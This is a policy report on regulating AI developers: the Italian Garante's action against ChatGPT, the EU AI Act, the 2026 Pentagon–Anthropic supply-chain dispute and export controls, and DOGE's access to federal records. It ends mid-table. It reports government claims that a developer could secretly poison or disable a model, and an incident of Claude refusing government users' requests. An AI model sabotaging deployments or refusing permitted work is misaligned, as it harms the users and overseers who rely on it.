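OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine conditions and offered to suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met the first seven. On 28 April the company reported that it had done so, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again.

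OpenAI published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data. It gave Europeans a form to object to this use or request deletion, and let users exclude their conversations from training. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. Younger children could still enter a false date, so the Garante separately required a plan for verifying ages. OpenAI had no reliable way to correct false statements its models made about people and said it was still researching the problem.

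This case was far more successful than the others. The Garante learned of the bug within days, had authority over the company, was independent of it, and restricted the company's conduct ten days after the bug occurred.

The Garante's demands were modest, however. It obtained notices, forms and an age screen, but didn't require OpenAI to retrain or withdraw its models. Its authority also covered only personal data, so the GDPR would have given it no obvious reason to intervene if ChatGPT had helped somebody write a computer virus without using anyone's personal data.

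### The fine and the court

The investigation continued for another year and a half. In the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), it fined OpenAI €15 million:

- €9 million for failing to establish a legal basis for training before it began, for inadequate notices and for the lack of age checks
- €5.68 million for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered
- €320,000 for not reporting the data breach to the Garante

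The second item arose because OpenAI had placed an interview and notices in newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that hadn't planned to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it uses people's data, whether or not its product becomes popular. But the fine was equal to less than six days of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, though OpenAI would have lost that money, unlike the Dutch tax authority when it was fined.

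It didn't have to pay, because the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, under which a company established in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is established in cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order, and the Irish authority formally recognised it in February 2024. The Garante sent Ireland the part of the case about false statements, because that problem was continuing, but kept the violations it considered finished. The court ruled that the Garante should have transferred everything, since it hadn't reached a final decision when Ireland took over.

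ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the judges considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so they didn't decide whether the company had a legal basis for training on Italians' data. The law firm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the annulled fine was the only one any authority had imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI product.

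The one-stop shop spares companies from parallel cases in many countries, but it lets a foreign developer choose its main regulator by choosing where to open an office. National authorities can still take provisional measures in an emergency. In Italy such measures had far more effect than the fine, because OpenAI wanted to restore its service and had to change it first.

### What the AI Act adds

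The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and adds duties that apply directly to developers. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, test the models by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties cover a model that could help somebody make a weapon, even if it has never processed personal data.

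South Korea's stricter duties apply only to models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, are state of the art, and pose severe risks. A company selling a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in both the EU and South Korea would therefore face the stricter duties in the EU, where the threshold is lower, but not in South Korea.

The AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 its parent body, the European Commission, has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so a developer couldn't repeat OpenAI's argument that the wrong country had punished it. But national authorities can't step in under these rules if the Commission is slow to act, whereas the Garante could act on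 its own in March 2023.

Enforcement has barely begun, and several parts of the system are weak. The most detailed instructions for developers are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. At the end of July 2026, general-purpose models still had no official technical standard. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that the AI Office has too few resources for its job, so developers may end up leading the code's implementation.

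The EU has postponed much of the rest of the Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved most rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delays mainly affect particular uses of AI, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply. Until the postponed rules take effect, job applicants rejected by an AI system will depend mostly on older data protection and discrimination law.

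### Whether countries without developers can influence them

The policy analyst Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks these governments can no longer do much to shape how American companies develop AI. He considers the AI Act's code of practice well designed but expects it to fail once it becomes burdensome, because a developer could ask the US administration for help and use its own economic weight. He thinks the EU spread its privacy rules abroad partly because few senior politicians were paying attention, and that AI gets far too much attention for that to work again.

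He would rather have these governments prepare for AI that others build, for example by investing in defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism and planning for profits and jobs moving abroad. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that such countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But access to the best models isn't guaranteed. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, points to the American export controls that briefly cut off one of Anthropic's models in 2026.

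Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the twenty jurisdictions already follow this advice, since their rules mainly concern how people use AI. This is only a partial answer, because Leicht asks for defences and economic plans as well as rules on deployment. Their stronger point is that governments can fix many of the gaps themselves, without waiting for a treaty. A parliament could give its evaluation institute power to act on a dangerous result, or appoint someone to watch for breaches of an existing ban. Dubai's international financial centre did something similar in 2026 by adding a certification scheme to the AI restrictions in its 2023 data protection rules. A country with no power over a developer could also send its incident records to the EU's AI Office, which has some power over developers.

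A government could write a better law, as these proposals show, but the law would work only if foreign developers obeyed it. The Italian case is some evidence that they might. OpenAI offered within days to meet the Garante, and it changed its service for a country with 1.8 million monthly users. But the changes were cheap and did not require altering the model. Leicht's argument is about expensive demands, such as retraining or withholding a model, and the Garante never made one.

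A developer can also leave a country if it finds a regulator's demand too burdensome, as OpenAI did in Italy for four weeks in 2023. Most Italians could manage without ChatGPT then. If hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on a few foreign models, a regulator will find it much harder to risk losing them, even if its legal powers stay the same.

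## The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI could switch ChatGPT off in Italy while it negotiated with the regulator, but an American developer cannot escape the US government that way. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, clashed with the US government as both its regulator and its customer. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use, and the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw two models. The laws behind these decisions date from 2018 or earlier, before chatbots like Claude were on the market.

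### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

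The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

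Both sides accepted that the Pentagon must obey the law, so they disagreed only about legal uses that Anthropic's terms would forbid. For example, US agencies can often buy people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Human analysts might use these records to follow a few hundred people, but an AI system could work out the movements and friendships of everyone in a city. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that existing law was not written to deal with this kind of surveillance. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar argument in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

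No US statute bans autonomous weapons outright either. The Pentagon has a directive on human judgment in the use of force, but it can rewrite that directive. Amodei's objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons was largely technical, since he thought it wasn't yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave.

The Pentagon worried that a supplier would have a say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, says its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That call could take too long if a swarm of drones were approaching a base. An Anthropic executive then questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC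 Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security by compromising military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and obtain Claude without the company's limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to fill government orders.

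Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that makes aircraft for the military from using Claude in its accounts department.

### Two statutes and two courts

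Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Both laws required him to determine in writing that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
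| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The conduct | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise *subverting* it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* it |
| A safeguard against misuse | Notice to committees of Congress, with reasons | Notice to the supplier and a chance to reply, which can come afterwards if the matter is urgent |
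| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because of the difference shown in the last row. Congress let only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges to exclusions under § 4713, as that court's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. Congress made no such rule for § 3252, so Anthropic challenged that designation before Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

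This arrangement favoured the government, which needed only one win to keep contractors away from Claude, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. If Anthropic had had a 50% chance of winning in each court, and the results had been independent, it would have had a 25% chance of escaping both designations.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled against the government on almost every claim.

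She decided that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in § 3252, because Congress had aimed it at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

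The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed only in having questioned the Pentagon and publicly criticised its terms.

Anthropic claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. To prove this under the First Amendment, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have responded the same way without the speech. Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile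 manner through the press".

She didn't believe the government would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had only refused the contract term. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That would be an odd thing to write to a company he thought might sabotage the armed forces.

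Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to correct the factual errors before the punishment began. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Anthropic had never disputed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

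### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Because Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", he wrote, the company's "noble intentions" didn't matter. RedState quotes his conclusion that manipulation by Anthropic was therefore a "certainty" as well as a risk.

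The majority could reach this result without contradicting Lin's reading of § 3252. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, because the words "adversary" and "subvert" in that statute suggest a hostile motive. The government had told the appeals court in early September that the designations were distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

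The facts support the argument about training less than the wording does. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some things, such as helping make biological weapons. But in Claude Gov, the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were only contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The D.C. Circuit also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model in the 2025 incident that the government cited repeatedly before Lin, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

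A defender of the majority can answer that the Pentagon would eventually want a newer Claude, and that no set of tests can cover everything a soldier might ask it. A refusal that appeared only in a rare situation could still ruin an operation. That risk is real, but it applies to any supplier's model, including those from companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the principle that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. For example, a rule against "stealing, defacing or otherwise handling" library books presumably doesn't forbid reading them. Since the words before "otherwise manipulate" include "sabotage" and "maliciously", she would limit the phrase to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing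 lawful restrictions in good faith.

Lawyers for contractors have found alarming examples of what the ruling could cover. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the majority's reading could apply to a software company merely because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The Pentagon probably won't blacklist companies for either reason, but the ruling leaves that decision largely to the Pentagon.

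### The same evidence, read twice

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but their conclusions about the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it had rejected a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The court noted that the Pentagon had never punished Anthropic during years of public advocacy, and had continued to seek its business after the company published articles about AI safety. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations. She thought the Pentagon was willing to make a deal in private once it had made a public example of the company.

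Lin's explanation fits the email of 4 March better. The D.C. Circuit's explanation also has some support, because the Pentagon announced its measures only after Anthropic had finally refused the term. On this evidence, the Pentagon may have had both motives. The result would then depend on whether it would have imposed the same penalty on a company that refused quietly, which nobody can observe.

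The courts also differed over how much notice Anthropic deserved. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear the company's objections afterwards. But the Pentagon had given itself six months to phase Claude out, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat.

A month earlier, the same appeals court had decided a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese company that makes sensors for cars. The government had labelled Hesai a "Chinese military company" without proper notice. The court said, in a passage Lin quotes, that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond would have made no difference. In Anthropic's case, the majority concluded that advance notice wouldn't have affected Hegseth's decision.

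### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or *en banc* (before all the court's active judges). Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process and ignores clear evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a narrower purpose.

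The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a prediction. A rehearing wouldn't by itself end the exclusion, because the Pentagon's order applies until a court suspends or overturns it.

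### What stayed in force

For much of 2026, interim decisions mattered more than final ones. Lin's order of 26 March suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under § 3252. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under § 4713. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

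Civilian agencies could therefore keep using Claude, while the Pentagon could remove it and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was legal.

Contractors may go further than the law requires. The ban covers products they use "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, and it is unclear whether this includes, for example, personnel software that runs on Claude. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. If many do, the lawful order will have much the same effect as the wider ban that nobody could defend in court.

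The Pentagon had other suppliers ready. In June 2025 it had given OpenAI an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and in July it had given Google and xAI similar ones. OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Anthropic also lost some civilian business when one of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

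Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model, Mythos, which is especially good at finding security flaws in software. In April, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### Whether a supplier should be able to limit a government

The majority's most persuasive argument was that the government should decide how cautious military AI should be. If its developer makes it too cautious, it might fail during an operation, and if it isn't cautious enough, it might kill the wrong people. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance those risks. Americans can vote out a president but not Amodei, who answers to Anthropic's directors and, through them, partly to a trust that the public doesn't elect.

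Other developers could also set worse terms than Anthropic's. A developer could forbid the government to use its model in an antitrust investigation of the developer, or allow surveillance only of groups its owner disliked. These possibilities matter to anyone who approves of contract terms as a limit on the state. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). But he agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

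The argument for Anthropic starts from the same point. A supplier that declines a sale doesn't stop the government from doing anything if another supplier will sell it a similar product. The first supplier may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. If an engine maker warns that its engine hasn't passed tests in desert heat, few people would call this a veto over desert warfare. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning of this kind. Its limit on surveillance was closer to a political judgment, because Anthropic mainly objected to what the law allows.

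These principles conflict less than either side's language suggests. The Pentagon can choose not to depend on a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and a supplier can reject the Pentagon's terms without being treated as an enemy of the state. Ending the contract would have satisfied both principles and cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

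The Pentagon had one good reason to want more than termination, because Claude could still have reached its systems through other companies' products. It could have dealt with this by telling contractors not to use Claude in specified systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reviewing each system would be slow and expensive, and that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break". The court also doubted that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation, since the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion.

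A smaller company might not survive such a penalty, and other developers will have noticed that. A supplier that refuses one use now has to consider losing every contract connected with the Pentagon, not only the one in dispute. Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major companies warned Lin's court that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

### Export controls and the voluntary framework

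The dispute with the Commerce Department began while these cases were under way. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The main law in this area, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Wilful violations can lead to 20 years in prison. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, so a developer that can't check every user's citizenship may have to withdraw the product from everyone.

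The law fits AI models awkwardly because its drafters had in mind things that a buyer takes away, such as machine tools or chip designs. Sending the model itself to a customer in another country would clearly be an export. But most Claude users receive only its answers, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or rents.

In the same month, an executive order set out a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

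Lawfare argues that all this amounts to a licensing system in practice. The framework itself has no penalty for a developer that doesn't ask permission, but developers now know that the Commerce Department can have a model withdrawn. If officials asked a company to delay a launch by a month, it could legally refuse. But its customers might then build products on the new model and lose access to it overnight, so most companies would probably wait.

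This describes the incentives well, but there is little evidence of an established system. The evidence is mainly one forced withdrawal and one limited release, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful. A real licensing system would apply to every developer above some threshold, whereas the government can use this one selectively.

A check before release can be useful. Britain's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous ability in a model but cannot delay its release. The Commerce Department's action had an immediate effect on Anthropic's most advanced products, which few of the institutions in the other cases achieved. If those models had been dangerous, a lawsuit after the harm would have been a poor substitute for that action.

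Hardly anyone outside the government can judge whether it used the power well. A company that applies to sell a new drug gets published standards and written reasons, and can challenge a refusal in court. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. The government was also fighting Anthropic in two courts when it restricted the company's models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the restrictions were a security decision or part of that dispute.

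### Who could review the June decisions

Courts have much less power over export controls than they had over the Pentagon's designations. Lin struck down the § 3252 designation partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from this review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but it can't ask a judge to overturn a decision just for being unreasonable. The ordinary appeal goes to a senior official in the same department.

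The slowness of courts is another obstacle. Lin acted very quickly for a court, but her first order still came 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. Anthropic's models were available again after 19 days.

The request to OpenAI would be even harder to challenge, because there was no formal order for a judge to cancel. A company that agrees to a request has little reason to sue over it, and customers who wanted the model sooner would struggle to show that the government had violated their rights. The Supreme Court did hold in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials can't suppress speech by pressuring private companies. To use that precedent, a developer would have to prove that the government threatened it because of something the developer had said.

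### Courts, Congress and contract terms

The table applies the five questions to each possible limit. Courts and Congress could limit how the government treated Anthropic, while the contract terms were supposed to limit how the Pentagon used Claude.

| Question | Courts | Congress | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it learn of the conduct? | Yes, once Anthropic sued | Partly, because the Pentagon's letters left out required reasons | Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude |
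| Had it authority over the actor? | Yes over the designations, much less over export controls | Yes, it wrote the statutes | Only if the Pentagon agreed to the terms |
| Was it independent? | Yes, but judges defer heavily on national security | Formally, though the President's party may protect the administration | Anthropic was separate but wanted the government's business |
| Could it stop or punish? | Yes, and one of the two courts did | Yes, through new laws or budgets | Anthropic could object or sue, but not switch Claude off |
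| Did it act in time? | In California yes; in Washington the judgment came after the removal deadline | It didn't ask for the missing reasons | The terms applied in advance, until the Pentagon demanded their removal |

The courts handled most of these questions well but did not resolve the original disagreement. Both cases were about what the government could do to a supplier that refused to help, so neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. A person under surveillance might one day challenge it in court, but would first have to discover it.

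To guard against misuse of § 3252, Congress required the Pentagon to tell several committees which less intrusive measures it had considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any such measures, and the committees didn't ask for the missing explanation. The letters had legal consequences only because Anthropic sued and Judge Lin counted the letters as a violation.

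Congress could settle most of the dispute by defining "manipulate" more narrowly or by putting Anthropic's two limits into law. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied its AI. It would also answer the majority's best argument, because elected representatives would have chosen the limits. But the President could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses, whereas granting the powers took only ordinary majorities and a willing president.

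Of the three, only contract terms directly addressed how the military uses AI, and they were the easiest to escape. They bind a government only while it needs that supplier, and the Pentagon had at least three others. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model or try to compel one of the companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies still competed for the Pentagon's business.

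The terms were also hard to enforce while they applied. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a violation only if a user had reported it.

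## AI doing the work of officials who could refuse orders

Anthropic's contract terms depended on somebody inside the Pentagon being willing to report a violation. Many older limits on governments also depend on such people. If a president ordered an unlawful search of political opponents' tax records, the clerk who had to run it could refuse, stall or call a journalist. An AI system doing the clerk's job might do none of these things.

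The US executive branch employs nearly 3 million people and is adopting AI quickly. US officials, courts and watchdogs have also recently faced a determined attempt to bypass them, which gives some idea of how much protection human refusal offered before AI.

### How much AI the government uses

Federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their uses of AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget released the combined list for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise. The lower figure is probably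 more accurate, because the final total for 2024 was 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use hadn't changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The list also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It counts projects rather than work done, so a chatbot that 50,000 officials use every day can count the same as a pilot that three people are testing.

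Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", a label for AI that forms the "principal basis" of an important decision. The Biden administration used a broader test that also covered AI that significantly influenced the outcome. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 benefit claims by suspected fraud and an official investigates the top 200. The agency can say the official makes every decision, although the model's ranking determined who was investigated. Brookings found that agencies removed the high-risk label from 32 systems between 2024 and 2025, nine of them used in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these removals by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

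Agencies are supposed to report how they test and monitor high-impact AI systems and how people can appeal. More than 85% of the systems in operation lacked some of this information. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with the risk rules or stop using the systems. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, missed the deadline. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI disclosed 50 uses in January, but its chief AI officer later put the number of approved uses at 139. The FBI had not completed the risk requirements for any of its nine deployed high-impact systems.

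### DOGE and the officials in its way

On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team first led by Elon Musk, to modernise the government's technology. DOGE's staff soon asked the Social Security Administration for access to records that identified individuals. The agency holds bank details, tax information and medical histories for nearly everyone in the country. Its career officials resisted and then resigned. A new acting head then granted the access, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026).

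The Privacy Act of 1974, passed after the Watergate scandal, already covered such requests. With few exceptions, it bars agencies from disclosing a person's records without that person's consent, as the digital rights group EFF explains. Unions and a retirees' group sued in February 2025. Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily blocked DOGE's access in March, and in April she issued a longer-lasting injunction that let trained and vetted staff see only anonymised data.

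The Supreme Court suspended that injunction on 6 June 2025, over the objections of three justices (SCOTUSblog, *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees*, 2025). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the government had shown no need for the data (quoted in PBS, *Supreme Court allows DOGE team to access Social Security systems*). The same day, the Court halted an order that would have made DOGE give internal records to a watchdog group. Both rulings were interim, so neither decided whether DOGE had acted legally (CAFE, *DOGE Case Briefs*), but DOGE could use the data in the meantime.

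In April 2026, a majority of the appeals court's judges accepted that the unions' members had suffered a real injury. Judge Toby Heytens compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a psychiatric patient's journal, which wrongs the patient even if the janitor never tells anyone. The court still cancelled the injunction, because the unions hadn't shown that the harm was irreparable. A later judgment could award damages or order DOGE to delete the data.

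That reasoning already looked doubtful when the court published it. In January the government had admitted giving the courts inaccurate information. DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved. The agency can't determine what they shared or whether it is still on the server, so a judge can't effectively order the copies deleted. One DOGE staff member had also signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a group that wanted to overturn election results, according to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*. The appeals court called the admissions "alarming" but had to decide the case on the evidence from 2025. Judge Robert King complained in his dissent that the lower court had received "patently false information", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns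 Mount* (2026).

The case continues with better evidence. Hollander approved a broad request for documents and testimony in April, according to Law&Crime's *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case*. In June she refused to rescind or suspend an order she had made on 14 April, as her ruling in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) shows.

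A case about the government's personnel office went further. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that Judge Denise Cote ruled against the office on 20 October 2026. Between 20 January and 6 March 2025, it had given 20 people from DOGE access to at least 14 systems, nearly always with an administrator's powers. Some received those powers before finishing their security training, while the office's own database administrators temporarily lost theirs. An internal review had found no sign that anyone copied the plaintiffs' data out of the office's systems. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that Cote hasn't yet chosen a remedy and that many of the DOGE staff have left the government.

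Cote found that the personnel office's existing rules had been adequate but officials had ignored them. She wrote that "even the most rigorous procedures cannot secure compliance by those willing to disregard them." Another judge, John Bates, couldn't decide a similar case without a trial, because the two sides disagreed over whether DOGE's staff counted as employees of the agencies whose data they used. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, the unions' arguments largely rest on this issue.

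### Watchdogs and whistleblowers

Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from the inside, might have found out much of this sooner. But in January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that the removals were illegal but didn't reinstate anyone, since the president could give proper notice and remove them again.

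Employees filled part of the gap by reporting concerns about DOGE's handling of data. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, reported that DOGE had put more than 300 million people's data at risk by uploading it to a cloud account outside normal oversight (Associated Press' *Social Security watchdog opens probe into alleged misuse of data* (2026)). In March 2026 the agency's inspector general began reviewing an anonymous complaint about a former DOGE employee. Another whistleblower alleged, in an account first published by The Washington Post, that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have kept two databases and wanted to share the data with a private employer. The agency denies this, and nobody has publicly verified it, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026).

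The table puts the five questions to the people and institutions that might have stopped DOGE.

| Question | Career officials | Inspectors general | Courts |
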